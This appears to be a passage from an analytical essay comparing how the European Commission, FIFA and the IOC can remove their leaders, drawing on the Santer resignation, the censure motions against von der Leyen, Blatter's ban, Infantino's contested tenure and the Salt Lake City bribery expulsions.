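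Appointing a Commission takes far fewer votes than removing one. In November 2024 Parliament approved Ursula von der Leyen's second Commission by 370 votes to 282, with 36 abstentions. The 282 votes against were 79 short of the minimum for censure.

Parliament also cannot censure the President alone, because the commissioners are collectively responsible for what the Commission does. An MEP who only wants a new President has to vote to dismiss every commissioner, including the one from his or her own country. The one partial exception is the High Representative, who runs EU foreign policy and is also a vice-president of the Commission. If Parliament censured the Commission, the High Representative would lose the Commission duties, but lawyers disagree about whether he or she would keep the foreign policy post.

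### The fall of the Santer Commission

Jacques Santer, a former prime minister of Luxembourg, was a second choice for Commission President after Britain vetoed the Belgian prime minister in 1994. Parliament approved his nomination by only 22 votes.

His downfall began with the Commission's accounts. Each year Parliament decides whether to grant "discharge", or approval of how the Commission managed the budget. In March 1998, after the EU's auditors declined to vouch for the payments made in 1996, Parliament postponed the decision. Allegations of fraud and favouritism multiplied, and in December MEPs refused discharge by 270 votes to 225, according to The Irish Times' *Commission faces censure motion on budget of '96*.

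Santer challenged Parliament to back his team or sack it. Pauline Green, leader of the Socialists, then the largest group, tabled a censure motion and immediately said her group would vote against it. According to the journalist Gareth Harding, she wanted to call the bluff of the Christian Democrats, Greens and Liberals who had opposed the discharge.

The Christian Democrats in the EPP preferred to target two Socialist commissioners, Edith Cresson of France and Manuel Marín of Spain. Collective responsibility suited the Socialists because a vote against the whole Commission was less likely to succeed than a vote against two of its members.

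Both attempts failed on 14 January 1999. After heavy lobbying by national governments, MEPs voted by almost four to one against demanding the dismissal of Cresson and Marín, as European Voice (1999), a Brussels newspaper, reported. They also rejected a censure motion from the French MEP Hervé Fabre-Aubrespy, by 293 votes to 232 with 27 abstentions. The motion fell more than a hundred votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed, but no earlier censure motion had won nearly as many votes. The Greens said that Santer now led "a zombie Commission", according to a report in the archive European Sources Online.

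In return for its survival, the Commission accepted an inquiry by a Committee of Independent Experts, whose members it helped nominate. Some critics complained that Parliament was handing its own job to outsiders. The committee had five weeks to examine a fixed list of allegations.

The Committee of Independent Experts published its *First report on allegations regarding fraud, mismanagement and nepotism* on 15 March 1999. It found no commissioner personally involved in fraud and no proof that any had profited from it. But several commissioners had said they did not know about problems that were common knowledge in their departments, and the committee treated this as an admission that they had lost control. It held Cresson responsible for one case of favouritism and for failing to act on years of irregularities in a programme she ran. It cleared Santer of favouritism but found that he had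 taken no meaningful interest in the Commission's Security Office, which was his responsibility and had become a "state within a state". The committee also complained that it was becoming difficult to find anyone with "even the slightest sense of responsibility".

The Greens and the British Conservatives called for the whole Commission to resign, and the Liberals joined them. According to European Sources Online, Green then warned that Parliament would vote the commissioners out unless they all resigned. Her group had backed Santer in January, so this was the first threat with enough votes behind it. Santer could not persuade Cresson to leave and had no power to dismiss her. All twenty commissioners resigned that night, a week before Parliament was due to discuss the report. Like Paul Wolfowitz at the World Bank eight years later, they left before anyone had to vote on removing them.

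An EU court later ruled, in a case brought by British Airways, that the simultaneous resignations were voluntary and individual because Parliament had not passed a censure motion. This may be legally correct, but it describes the events poorly.

The outgoing commissioners stayed until September, when Parliament approved a new Commission under Romano Prodi that included four of them. Pat Cox, who had led the Liberals, later called the episode a "high act of parliamentarism", according to EUI's *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 3)*. Voters apparently did not share his view, as turnout in that year's European elections fell by seven percentage points, to below half for the first time.

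### Removing a single commissioner

All twenty commissioners lost their jobs in 1999, partly because one of them would not resign. Prodi made his commissioners promise to leave if he asked them to, and the treaties now oblige them to do so. Parliament can ask the President to withdraw confidence in a commissioner, and the President must then either ask the commissioner to resign or explain to MEPs why not. According to Del Monte, Parliament had never made such a request during a commissioner's term as of 2024.

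The Commission's President can also act without Parliament. In 2012 John Dalli, the Maltese health commissioner, left after a meeting with President José Manuel Barroso about an anti-fraud investigation. Dalli later claimed that Barroso had dismissed him, but the EU's judges found that he had resigned voluntarily.

These changes probably made the President safer. A President under pressure can now require another commissioner to resign, but no one has the same power over the President, so MEPs who object to the President still have to censure the whole Commission.

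The EU Court of Justice can also compulsorily retire any commissioner, including the President, for serious misconduct or unfitness for office under Articles 245 and 247 of the treaty. Under Article 245, it can take away a commissioner's pension as well. Parliament cannot bring such a case against the President; only a majority of governments or the President's own colleagues can.

Cresson's case shows how slow this can be. The Commission took her to the Court over the favouritism the experts had described. In 2006, seven years after she resigned, the judges ruled that she had breached the obligations of her office. It was too late to retire her, and they let her keep her pension. The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Geelhoed, had argued that commissioners must behave irreproachably and that some institution must be able to punish those who misuse their powers. The judgment confirmed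 that favouritism by a commissioner breaches EU law, but Cresson suffered little beyond damage to her reputation.

### The motions against von der Leyen

Von der Leyen, a German member of the EPP, has been President since 2019. Her second Commission survived four censure motions between July 2025 and January 2026. MEPs had tabled nine in total between 1979 and 2024.

| Date of vote | Tabled by | Main grounds | For | Against | Abstained |
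|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | Gheorghe Piperea, a Romanian conservative | Private texts with the head of Pfizer, misuse of EU funds, alleged interference in elections | 175 | 360 | 18 |
| 9 October 2025 | Patriots for Europe (far right) | The EU's trade deal with the United States, among others | 179 | 378 | 37 |
| 9 October 2025 | The Left | The same trade deal, climate and social policy, transparency, international law | 133 | 383 | 78 |
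| 22 January 2026 | Patriots for Europe | The trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur | 165 | 390 | 10 |

A motion needs at least 361 votes, and none of the four won even half that number. The January motion should have had the best chance, because farmers were demonstrating outside Parliament and MEPs had voted the day before to refer the Mercosur agreement to the Court of Justice, as Euronews (2026) reported. The referral passed by 334 votes to 324. Many MEPs who doubted the agreement were evidently unwilling to bring down the Commission over it. HowTheyVote.eu's *Motion of censure on the Commission* (2026), a record of each member's vote, shows that one EPP member and two Socialists voted in favour.

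The vote counts overstate von der Leyen's support. In July 2025 the Socialists, liberals and Greens said they opposed the motion only because it came from the far right, according to The European Correspondent's *A president without a mandate*.

No further motion had come to a vote by early December 2026. In a November interview with Politico, Kinga Gál, a co-chair of the Patriots, agreed that the group could force von der Leyen out if it gained more power in the European Council, and added that they had already tried in Parliament, according to Lenta.ru's *Фон дер Ляйен захотели сместить* (2026). The European Council has no power to censure the Commission, so national leaders would have to press her to resign or use the court route.

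### Does the threat work without a successful vote?

Parliament has never passed a censure motion. Del Monte lists thirteen motions between 1972 and 2024, ten of which came to a vote. The four against von der Leyen bring the number of votes to fourteen. The two-thirds rule may seem to explain this record and make the power symbolic.

But none of the fourteen motions received more votes for than against, so all of them, including the one against Santer, would also have failed under a simple majority. The high threshold may still have influenced the voting, since a large group has little reason to split over a motion that cannot pass. I suspect party interest matters more, because the groups big enough to carry a motion usually have commissioners of their own.

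There is better evidence that the threat of censure works without a successful vote. In February 1997, after a parliamentary inquiry into the Commission's handling of mad cow disease, a censure motion failed by 326 votes to 118. Parliament still gave the Commission six months to act on the inquiry's recommendations, under threat of censure. The Commission largely complied, and even proposed a treaty amendment to extend the EU's powers over health. Two years later, the same approach of an inquiry and a deadline ended in the Santer Commission's resignation.

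In both cases an inquiry had established facts that were hard to dismiss, and large groups were prepared to act on them. The motions of 2025 and 2026 had neither advantage. The Patriots have 85 members, enough to table a motion alone whenever two months have passed since the last vote. Losing does them little harm, and each defeat lets von der Leyen claim that a majority still supports her. After the October votes she thanked MEPs for their "strong support", though DW pointed out that it came from only just over half of them. The Commission has less reason to fear motions if they become routine.

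Even so, the first of these motions had some effect. DW's *EU's von der Leyen sails through no-confidence vote* (2025) reports that some of von der Leyen's centrist supporters used it to air grievances and secure policy promises. They could bargain because she needed their votes.

That bargaining power may matter again. On 25 November 2026 the Socialists and liberals suspended coalition talks with the EPP after it again sided with the far right, according to Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026). But the two groups would struggle to carry out a threat of censure, because even with the Greens and The Left they have 311 votes and would need at least 50 more from the EPP or the parties to its right.

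## FIFA: re-election, prosecutors and the ethics committee

FIFA's President, like the European Commission's, answers to an assembly that can end a presidency without a finding of misconduct. The voters in FIFA's assembly are national football federations, which all receive money from FIFA. They re-elected Sepp Blatter in May 2015, two days after police arrested seven football officials in Zurich. That December, FIFA's ethics committee banned him from football.

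### Who votes and who pays

FIFA is a Swiss association of 211 national federations. Each federation has one vote in its Congress, so the German federation, with more than seven million members, has the same vote as the federation of Montserrat, an island of fewer than 5,000 people. Each federation also belongs to one of six continental confederations, which have no vote in the Congress. The federations elect FIFA's governing board, the Council, through these confederations, and FIFA's statutes set how many seats each confederation gets.

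| Confederation | Federations voting in the Congress | Council seats, besides the President's |
|---|---|---|
| UEFA (Europe) | 55 | 9 |
| CAF (Africa) | 54 | 7 |
| AFC (Asia) | 46 | 7 |
| Concacaf (North and Central America, Caribbean) | 35 | 5 |
| OFC (Oceania) | 11 | 3 |
| CONMEBOL (South America) | 10 | 5 |

If every federation votes, 106 votes are a majority. Teams from Europe and South America have won every men's World Cup, but those two continents together have only 65 votes, and the other four confederations have 146.

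FIFA earns most of its money from the men's World Cup and pays part of it to the federations. Its Forward development programme offered each federation up to $8 million for 2023 to 2026, including $5 million for running costs. At the full rate, grants to a bare majority of 106 federations would cost $848 million, less than 8 per cent of the $11 billion in revenue that FIFA originally budgeted for those years. A small Caribbean or Pacific federation may get most of its income from these grants, while the German or English federation would hardly notice losing one.

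Every federation qualifies for the grants however it votes, so the money does not buy votes in any simple sense. But a President who raises the grants can take credit for them, and a federation that depends on them has reason to be wary of a challenger with other plans. Candidates know this, and when Gianni Infantino ran in 2016 he promised much larger payments and told the Congress just before it voted that "the money of FIFA is your money".

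FIFA defends the system on the grounds that redistribution is one of its main purposes. A federation in a poor country could never sell television rights worth $8 million, and equal votes stop the rich federations from keeping the proceeds. This argument is reasonable, but the system also means that a President can lose the confidence of players, clubs, supporters and sponsors without losing any support in the Congress.

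### The arrests and the vote

Blatter, who is Swiss, had been President since 1998 and was seeking a fifth term. On 27 May 2015, two days before the election, Swiss police acting on a request from the United States arrested seven officials at a Zurich hotel. Prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of nine football officials and five business executives. It alleged more than $150 million in bribes and kickbacks over 24 years, mostly for the media and marketing rights to tournaments in the Americas.

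Swiss prosecutors collected documents at FIFA's headquarters the same day. They were separately investigating the choice of Russia and Qatar to host the 2018 and 2022 World Cups. Neither the American nor the Swiss prosecutors had accused Blatter of anything.

Michel Platini, the president of UEFA, asked Blatter to resign on 28 May, but Blatter refused. On 29 May Blatter won 133 votes to 73 for Prince Ali bin al-Hussein of Jordan. He was a few votes short of the two-thirds then required to win in the first round, but Prince Ali withdrew before the second. Under the present statutes, more than half of the valid votes is enough when only two candidates stand, so Blatter would have won in the first round.

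He received 65 per cent of the valid votes. In a poll of some 35,000 football fans in 30 countries, published that week by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, four in five said he should not stand again. The respondents were users of a football app and not a representative sample, but sampling alone does not explain the gap between the poll and the vote.

On 2 June, four days after winning, Blatter announced that he would give up the presidency once an extraordinary Congress had elected a successor. He said he had a mandate from FIFA's members but not from "the entire world of football". He did not say what had changed since the vote, but American newspapers had linked his Secretary General, Jérôme Valcke, to a $10 million payment that interested the prosecutors, and had then reported that the prosecutors were investigating Blatter himself.

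He stayed in office after the announcement. In late June he told a Swiss newspaper that he had not resigned and had only put his mandate in the hands of the Congress. In July FIFA's board set the election for 26 February 2016, almost nine months after he had said he would leave.

### From criminal inquiry to ban

The Swiss attorney general's office opened criminal proceedings against Blatter on 25 September 2015. The office suspected him of selling television rights to the Caribbean Football Union too cheaply and of making an improper payment of two million Swiss francs to Platini in 2011. Both men said the payment was overdue salary for advisory work that Platini had done between 1998 and 2002.

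On 2 October Coca-Cola, McDonald's, Visa and the brewer of Budweiser, all FIFA sponsors, called on Blatter to leave immediately. He refused, and his lawyer said that leaving would not be in FIFA's best interests.

Six days later FIFA's ethics committee suspended Blatter, Platini and Valcke for 90 days. Issa Hayatou of Cameroon, the longest-serving vice-president, took over as acting President. The committee has an investigatory chamber, which gathers evidence and was led in 2015 by Cornel Borbély, a former Swiss prosecutor, and an adjudicatory chamber, which decides cases and was then led by Hans-Joachim Eckert, a German judge.

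On 21 December the adjudicatory chamber banned Blatter and Platini from all football activity for eight years. It dismissed the bribery charge but found that Blatter had given Platini an undue gift and had a conflict of interest. The two men's written contract provided for much less money than Platini received, and the chamber did not believe their account of an oral agreement to pay the rest.

Under the statutes, a banned official can appeal within FIFA and then to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, but the ban normally stays in force during the appeal. FIFA's Appeal Committee cut both bans to six years in February 2016, in recognition of the two men's services to football. CAS reduced Platini's ban to four years in May. In December it upheld Blatter's six-year ban, finding that the payment had no basis in a contract and that he had wrongly credited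 Platini with pension contributions. In 2021 the ethics committee banned Blatter for a further six years and eight months, until 2028, over bonuses that he and other senior officials had received.

In November 2021, prosecutors brought criminal charges against Blatter and Platini for fraud and other offences over the payment. A federal criminal court acquitted both in July 2022 because it had serious doubts about the prosecution's account and could not rule out that the oral agreement existed. The appeal judges acquitted them again in March 2025, and that August the prosecutors decided not to take the case further.

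The acquittals do not show that the ban was wrong, because CAS requires only that the evidence leave its arbitrators "comfortably satisfied", a lower standard than criminal courts use. But the ethics committee and the criminal courts disagreed about whether the same conversation could have taken place, and the committee's decision kept Platini, the favourite to succeed Blatter, out of the election. European federations turned instead to Infantino, his general secretary at UEFA, who won the second round in February 2016 with 115 votes to 88 for Sheikh Salman of Bahrain.

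### Who ended Blatter's presidency

The federations already knew about the arrests when they re-elected Blatter, and they never voted to dismiss him. His opponents had just lost the secret ballot by 60 votes.

Prosecutors made the presidency much less attractive. Blatter stayed away from the Women's World Cup final in Canada that July, which FIFA presidents normally attend. Prosecutors also changed FIFA's interests, because American officials treated it as a victim of its own executives' crimes, and it could keep that status more easily if it was seen to deal with those executives. Sponsors added to the financial cost, and FIFA lost $122 million in 2015, partly because of legal fees. But neither prosecutors nor sponsors could remove Blatter. He lacked the immunity that the head of a treaty organization might have had, but being a suspect did not disqualify him from the presidency.

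Only the ethics committee was able to force Blatter out. Its suspension took away his powers on 8 October, and its later ban ruled out his staying on. If he would otherwise have left in February as planned, the committee shortened his presidency by less than five months, but his remarks in June leave some doubt that he would have left then.

The committee had been much gentler with him before. In 2013 Eckert reviewed bribes that a marketing company had paid to senior football officials in the 1990s, and called Blatter's conduct at most "clumsy". In December 2014 Michael Garcia, the American lawyer who then led the investigatory chamber, resigned after complaining that Eckert's public summary of his report on the 2018 and 2022 World Cups was incomplete and wrong. The committee suspended Blatter 13 days after Swiss prosecutors opened a case against him.

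Prosecution removed Blatter indirectly, by revealing a payment FIFA had made more than four years earlier and giving the ethics committee a reason to act on suspicion. The criminal case did not reach a verdict until July 2022, when he was acquitted. Removal by this route therefore depends heavily on whether an internal body will act when a prosecutor opens a case.

### New chairs for the ethics committee

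Within months of Infantino's election, the Congress began to change the terms on which the ethics committee worked. In May 2016 it gave the Council the power, for one year, to appoint and dismiss members of FIFA's independent committees. Domenico Scala, who chaired the audit committee and had helped design the reforms after the scandal, resigned in protest because the Council could now dismiss the people meant to oversee it. FIFA replied that he had misread the decision, and that its purpose was to fill vacancies quickly and allow the removal of members who breached their obligations.

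Borbély and Eckert kept their posts for that year. Their investigators examined Infantino's expenses and use of private flights, and cleared him in August 2016. In May 2017, when their terms were about to end, the Council declined to nominate them again. The two men said they had hundreds of cases pending and that the decision meant the end of reform at FIFA.

The Council proposed replacing them with María Claudia Rojas, a Colombian judge, in the investigatory chamber and Vassilios Skouris, a former president of the EU Court of Justice, in the adjudicatory chamber. The Congress elected them two days later. FIFA said that nobody had been dismissed, that the new chairs were recognized experts and that they better reflected the organization's diversity of region and gender. Skouris was certainly well qualified, but the diversity argument does not explain why both chairs had to be replaced at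 the same time, when a staggered change would have kept someone who knew the files.

The Council also dropped the chair of the governance committee, Miguel Maduro, a former advocate general at the same EU court. Two months earlier his committee had barred Vitaly Mutko, Russia's deputy prime minister, from standing for the Council, because FIFA's rules require political neutrality. Maduro later told a British parliamentary committee that FIFA's leadership had pressed him to let Mutko stand. FIFA replied that exchanges between its administration and its committees on important matters were logical and even desirable.

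The special power of 2016 has lapsed, and under the statutes only the Congress can now remove committee members. But the Council still chooses whom to propose, and the Congress may elect them all in a single vote unless ten federations object. Members serve four-year terms, which the Congress can renew twice. The Council also issues the Code of Ethics that the committee applies. A chair who wants another term therefore needs the approval of the Council, which is led by the FIFA president, whom the chair may have to investigate. Critics see the same weakness in the UN Secretary-General's renewable term.

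The vetting of members is also circular. A review committee within the governance committee checks candidates for the ethics committee, whose investigatory chamber checks candidates for the governance committee. This protects both committees from an unsuitable outsider, but gives little protection if the Council has chosen badly for both.

FIFA (2026) describes the changes made since Infantino's re-election in 2023, including a major restructuring of its standing committees, as a continuing effort to "optimise" the statutes. The statutes now list 35 standing committees, up from seven. FIFA argued that more committees would bring in more people, particularly women. The increase also creates many more seats for federation officials. The Council appoints committee members and can dismiss them at any time.

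### Counting Infantino's terms

The Congress adopted a limit of three terms on the day it first elected Infantino, in February 2016. He won again in 2019 and 2023, which on a simple count would make this his third term. In December 2022 he announced that the Council had clarified that the period from 2016 to 2019 did not count towards the limit, because he had only completed the term that Blatter won in 2015. He could therefore stand in 2027 and serve until 2031, which would give him fifteen years as president.

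The statutes can support either reading. They define a term as four years, beginning with an election in the year after a World Cup, and the 2016 election does not fit that description. But they exclude earlier service as a vice-president or Council member from the count and make no such exception for part of a presidential term, though the drafters could have added one.

The United States Constitution counts the rest of a predecessor's term toward the limit if the successor serves more than two years of it. By that test, Infantino's first three years and three months would count. FIFA's choice has some justification, since it would be unfair to count six months in office as a full term. But the Council settled the question after Infantino had taken office, at a meeting he chaired, and a term limit is meant to bind even a President whom the voters want to keep.

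### The Swiss case against Infantino

Infantino met Switzerland's attorney general, Michael Lauber, at least three times in 2016 and 2017, while Lauber's office was investigating football corruption. Nobody kept minutes, and the participants later said they could not remember the June 2017 meeting. Lauber offered his resignation in July 2020 after a court found that he had misled his supervisors about that meeting.

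A special prosecutor, Stefan Keller, opened criminal proceedings against Infantino on 30 July 2020 on suspicion of inciting Lauber, the attorney general, to abuse his office and breach official secrecy. Infantino said that he had met Lauber to offer FIFA's help and that doing so was no crime.

In 2015 the ethics committee suspended a President within two weeks of a similar announcement. In August 2020 it found no case against Infantino and closed the matter, and he went on working. His lawyers then challenged Keller, who had commented on the case in press releases, and in 2021 a federal court removed Keller from the case for apparent bias. Two new special prosecutors closed the proceedings in October 2023 because they found no evidence of an offence. Infantino called the decision a clear victory for himself and "the new FIFA".

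The case against Blatter was stronger. It involved a two-million-franc payment with no written basis, while Infantino's involved conversations that nobody had recorded. The outcome of Infantino's case also supports the committee's restraint, since a suspension would have kept a President out of office for more than three years over an accusation that came to nothing. It does not show how the committee would have treated stronger evidence. In both cases, though, the prosecutors' announcement did not itself decide whether the President stayed, which depended on a body whose members the Council had proposed.

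### The complaints of 2025 and 2026

FairSquare, a British human rights group, complained to the ethics committee in December 2025, after Infantino gave US President Donald Trump a new FIFA Peace Prize. The group said this broke FIFA's duty of political neutrality. *Infantino pressure builds as ethics and EU challenges converge* (Brown, 2026) reports that the committee acknowledged the complaint but had published nothing about it nine months later.

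At the 2026 World Cup, the American forward Folarin Balogun received a red card against Bosnia and Herzegovina, which carried an automatic ban from the next match. FIFA suspended the ban, and he played against Belgium. Trump later acknowledged calling Infantino about the case. FIFA maintains that its disciplinary bodies act independently, and no public evidence shows that Infantino passed on an instruction.

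FairSquare took its case to the International Olympic Committee, of which Infantino is a member because he heads FIFA. The IOC's ethics commission rejected the complaint in July as outside its remit, saying that every sports federation is independent, as LAOLA1's *Beschwerde gegen FIFA-Präsident Gianni Infantino abgelehnt* (2026) reports. In September FairSquare filed a second complaint with FIFA's own ethics committee, listing eight incidents and asking for a two-year ban. More than 100,000 people supported it.

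Norway's federation then made similar charges. *Infantino faces fresh crisis as Norway demands FIFA probe* (Innocent, 2026) reports that it complained in October to both the ethics and the governance committee. The federation asked them to examine the prize, the Balogun decision and a plan to bring private investors into FIFA's competitions, and to obtain the relevant messages and documents. Its president, Lise Klaveness, questioned whether Infantino had used powers that needed the Council's oversight.

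Critics also suspect that the ethics committee goes easy on Infantino's allies. In *Infantino faces fresh governance pressure over FIFA handling of Eto’o complaints* (Brown, 2026), former officials of Cameroon's federation allege that €567,570 in match fees went to the personal account of its president, Samuel Eto'o, who supports Infantino. They ask why no ethics inquiry is visible. The allegation is unproven, and outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is investigating in private or has shelved the complaints.

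None of these complaints had led to a public sanction when nominations for the next presidential election closed in November 2026.

### The investment plan and the 2027 election

The investor plan did Infantino more political damage than any ethics complaint. On 28 July 2026 he proposed moving the World Cup and FIFA's other commercial business into a $20 billion company, one-fifth owned by outside investors. FIFA chose a firm founded by Joshua Kushner, whose brother is Trump's son-in-law, as lead investor. Two days after the proposal, UEFA's 55 federations agreed to boycott FIFA's competitions, and the Asian and North American confederations also objected. A senior adviser resigned, and FIFA's chief operating officer, Kevin Lamour, called the plan "the project of one person". Infantino dropped it on 1 August, according to ABC7 Chicago's *UEFA declares no confidence in Infantino and vows accountability*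 (2026), an Associated Press report.

UEFA has about a quarter of the votes in the Congress, but a World Cup without European teams would be worth far less to broadcasters and sponsors. Its threat resembled the American threat to withhold dues from the chemical weapons organization in 2002. It defeated the plan within days but did not remove the president.

UEFA declared that it had lost confidence in FIFA's leadership. IANS's *Infantino Faces UEFA No-Confidence Threat After FIFA Scraps Deal* (2026) reported that all 55 UEFA federations would support a motion to remove Infantino if he did not resign. They could have forced an extraordinary Congress alone, since that takes only 43 federations. Europe, Asia and North America together have 136 votes, but the motion could still have failed if 31 of those federations had refused to follow their confederations, leaving it with 105.

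Some federations were already refusing to follow their confederations. Qatar, an Asian federation, had come out for Infantino, and *Four more nations come out in support of Gianni Infantino* (Chicken, 2026) reports that several federations attacked their own confederation's position. Delegates would also have voted openly, in front of a President who might survive the vote.

FIFA says its President has the support of those entitled to judge him. After a crisis meeting on 5 August, it announced that he had the "full support" of Secretary General Mattias Grafström and members of the management board (Euronews' *Infantino to remain as FIFA boss following crisis meeting* (2026)). That was weak evidence of confidence, because the President proposes the Secretary General for appointment by the Council and supervises his work. A few days later, FIFA condemned "a concerted and ongoing effort" to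 undermine Infantino (ARY News' *What next for beleaguered FIFA president Infantino?* (2026)). It has since accused UEFA of spreading misinformation to influence the election. UEFA does have an interest in the result, and Sáez's *Infantino confirma una nueva amenaza para su reelección en la FIFA* (2026) reports that it supports one of Infantino's challengers.

By late November no Congress had dismissed Infantino, and the dispute had moved to the election of 18 March 2027 in Rabat, Morocco. Three candidates had each obtained the required five nominations: Infantino; Philippe Diallo of the French federation, whom UEFA supports; and Kohzo Tashima, honorary president of the Japanese federation. According to *FIFA receives three presidential bids as Infantino faces challengers* (Gallagher, 2026), it would be Infantino's first contested election since 2016. The Congress re-elected him by acclamation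 in 2019 and 2023, when he had no opponent, so his support was last counted in 2016.

The candidates must first pass eligibility and integrity checks, and FIFA has to tell the federations by 18 February which of them it has admitted. FairSquare argues that Infantino should fail these checks. If FIFA refused to admit him, his presidency would end without a vote or an ethics ruling, though he could challenge the refusal at CAS. If all three candidates stand and all 211 federations attend, a candidate needs 141 votes to win in the first round. Once only two remain, more than half of the valid votes is enough. The ballot will be secret, unlike a vote on dismissal.

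## The IOC: expelled members and a president who stayed

The members of the International Olympic Committee (IOC) elect new members, elect the President from among themselves and are the only people who can expel a member. A FIFA President, by contrast, has to win the votes of federations that choose their own leaders. On 17 March 1999 the IOC's members expelled six colleagues over a bribery scandal. The same day they voted 86 to 2 to keep Juan Antonio Samaranch, who had been President for almost 19 years.

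### How co-option works

This way of choosing members is called co-option. The version of the Olympic Charter in force since June 2026 lets members, sports federations and national Olympic committees suggest candidates. A commission examines the candidates, and the Executive Board, which the President chairs, decides whom to propose. The Session then votes by secret ballot. Members serve eight years and can win further terms until they reach the age limit.

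Up to 70 IOC members sit as individuals. The other 45 seats are for active athletes, leaders of international federations and leaders of national committees, who lose their seats when they leave the post that qualified them. Outsiders can therefore end some memberships indirectly, but not those of members who sit as individuals. For example, if FIFA's Congress votes Gianni Infantino out in March 2027, he will also lose his IOC seat.

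Judging by the rule quoted in Deseret News' *IOC executive spared job amid Olympic scandal* (1998), the grounds for expulsion have hardly changed since the scandal. Reports differ on the majority needed at the time, with Deseret News giving two-thirds of the full assembly and others two-thirds of the members present. Today's rule counts only the votes cast, so abstentions make no difference.

Expelling a President would have to start in the fifteen-member Board, where a majority can call a meeting without the President's consent. The Board can suspend an accused member and remove any functions that derive from membership until the Session decides. Since the President must be a member, this may allow the Board to suspend a President, but no Board has tried.

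### The Salt Lake City scandal

Salt Lake City lost the 1998 Winter Olympics to Nagano, Japan, and then won the 2002 Games. In late 1998 reporters revealed that the city's organizers had paid for the studies of an IOC member's daughter. More cases came to light within days. The organizers had spent almost $400,000 on scholarships and similar help for 13 people, at least six of them close relatives of IOC members.

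In December Marc Hodler, a Swiss member of the Executive Board, publicly alleged that vote-buying was widespread. He soon said that "presidential orders" barred him from speaking further, according to Deseret News. He kept his post. But the expulsion rule covers anyone who knowingly endangers the IOC's interests, and a hostile majority could apply it to a whistleblower as easily as to a member who took bribes. An earlier President, Avery Brundage, had temporarily suspended Hodler in 1968 in a dispute over professional skiers.

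The IOC gave the inquiry to a commission led by Dick Pound, a Canadian lawyer and one of the IOC's own vice-presidents. In January 1999 the commission named 14 members who had received cash, free housing, scholarships or jobs for relatives. Pound called these "benefits" and refused to call them bribes, according to Sports Illustrated's *Breaking Point* (1999).

Three members had already resigned: David Sibandze of Swaziland, Bashir Attarabulsi of Libya, and Pirjo Haeggman of Finland, one of the first two women on the committee. Sibandze's son had been given a job in Salt Lake City's economic development office, according to Deseret News' *List of IOC members implicated in bribery scandal*. Attarabulsi's son said the organizers had paid his tuition and $700 a month, according to Swimming World's *IOC Members Implicated In Scandal*. The Board suspended six more members and asked them to resign,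 but only Charles Mukora of Kenya did.

In February, Salt Lake City's own ethics board counted more than $1.2 million in gifts, payments and other inducements to about a fifth of the IOC's members, The Christian Science Monitor's *Olympic problem* reports. The board implicated 24 members. Pound's commission then added Paul Wallwork of Samoa to the five members still facing expulsion.

Each of the six had 20 minutes to defend himself, and the Session then voted by secret ballot. The Los Angeles Times' *The Bucks Stop Here* lists the benefits and the votes.

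| Member | Reported benefits | To expel | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Claude Ganga, Republic of Congo | $270,000 in cash, medical care, travel and gifts, and a $60,000 profit on a land deal | 88 | 2 | 0 |
| Zein Abdel Gadir, Sudan | $17,000 for his son, and cash paid into a French bank account | 86 | 4 | 0 |
| Sergio Santander, Chile | $10,000 for his campaign for mayor | 76 | 12 | 0 |
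| Agustin Arroyo, Ecuador | Almost $21,000, mostly for his stepdaughter, and a golden retriever | 72 | 12 | 2 |
| Lamine Keita, Mali | More than $97,000 for his son at university | 72 | 16 | 1 |
| Paul Wallwork, Samoa | More than $67,000 in family travel, and a $30,000 loan to his wife, later repaid | 67 | 19 | 2 |

The choice of majority rule mattered only for Wallwork. Expulsion required 60 or 61 votes, depending on the report, and would have required 58 under the present rule. If it had required two-thirds of the whole membership, he might have kept his seat. The Independent's *Samaranch escapes the bloodletting* counts about 100 members besides the accused, so that threshold would have been at least 67 votes.

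The IOC had expelled only seven members since its founding in 1894, none of them for corruption. The last, expelled in 1962, had failed to pay his hotel bill at the Rome Olympics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IOC Expels Six Members Linked to Bribery Scandal*.

All six came from developing countries, and Santander complained that "the little countries are being made to pay". Wallwork pointed to Phil Coles of Australia, who had received only a warning and whose country was about to host the 2000 Games. "How can you possibly remove a person like that?" he asked (reprinted in Sports Business Daily, 1999). Pound had argued in January that the members facing expulsion had accepted more valuable gifts than those who were only warned. That explanation fits Ganga well but Santander less well, although cash for a political campaign is harder to excuse than a free trip.

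The unevenness came partly from the penalties available. Pound had said in February that for a real breach "we basically have only one sanction, and that's expulsion", according to The Independent's *Olympic Games*. Ten other members received warnings and kept their seats and votes.

### Why the members kept Samaranch

In January, Samaranch had refused to resign and said he would ask the March Session for a vote of confidence, CBS News reported. Senior officials were rumoured to be plotting to oust him. He held the vote by secret ballot before the expulsions, according to The Irish Times' *Samaranch vote pays off*. He told the members that he accepted responsibility for the crisis and for leading the IOC through it. Two members voted against him and two abstained.

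One reason the IOC expelled the six but kept its President is that the inquiry was about who had taken gifts from Salt Lake City. It had specific evidence against the six and recommended no action against the President. A member could reasonably think that Ganga had sold his vote and that Samaranch had merely supervised badly.

Poor supervision can still end a tenure. Two days before the IOC vote, Jacques Santer's European Commission resigned over a report that was largely about poor supervision. Santer faced a parliament he had not chosen that was ready to vote him out, whereas most IOC members had joined under Samaranch.

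Gratitude cannot fully explain the vote, because four of the six expelled members had also joined during Samaranch's presidency. Fear is a poor explanation too, since the ballot was secret. Members had no rival candidate to vote for, and the Sydney Olympics were 18 months away. Samaranch had also chosen the question and the day, and members had no report on his own conduct in front of them. This made the vote a much weaker test than a motion from his opponents would have been.

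The members were probably also thinking of their own position. By then, inquiries had implicated 34 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times. If they had blamed the President for a culture of gifts, people would have asked who else had benefited from it. Expelling six members let the rest present the scandal as the work of a few. The Toronto Star reported that many people saw the six as scapegoats, according to Sports Business Daily.

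### Congress, sponsors and the reforms of 1999

US Senator John McCain, whose committee had scheduled hearings on the IOC for April, said the expulsions did nothing about the organization's "utter lack of transparency and accountability". The House of Representatives also held an inquiry. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *IOC Promises Reforms*, a magazine report from that March, describes sponsors as still wary. None of these critics had a vote in the IOC, but American broadcasters and companies supplied much of its income.

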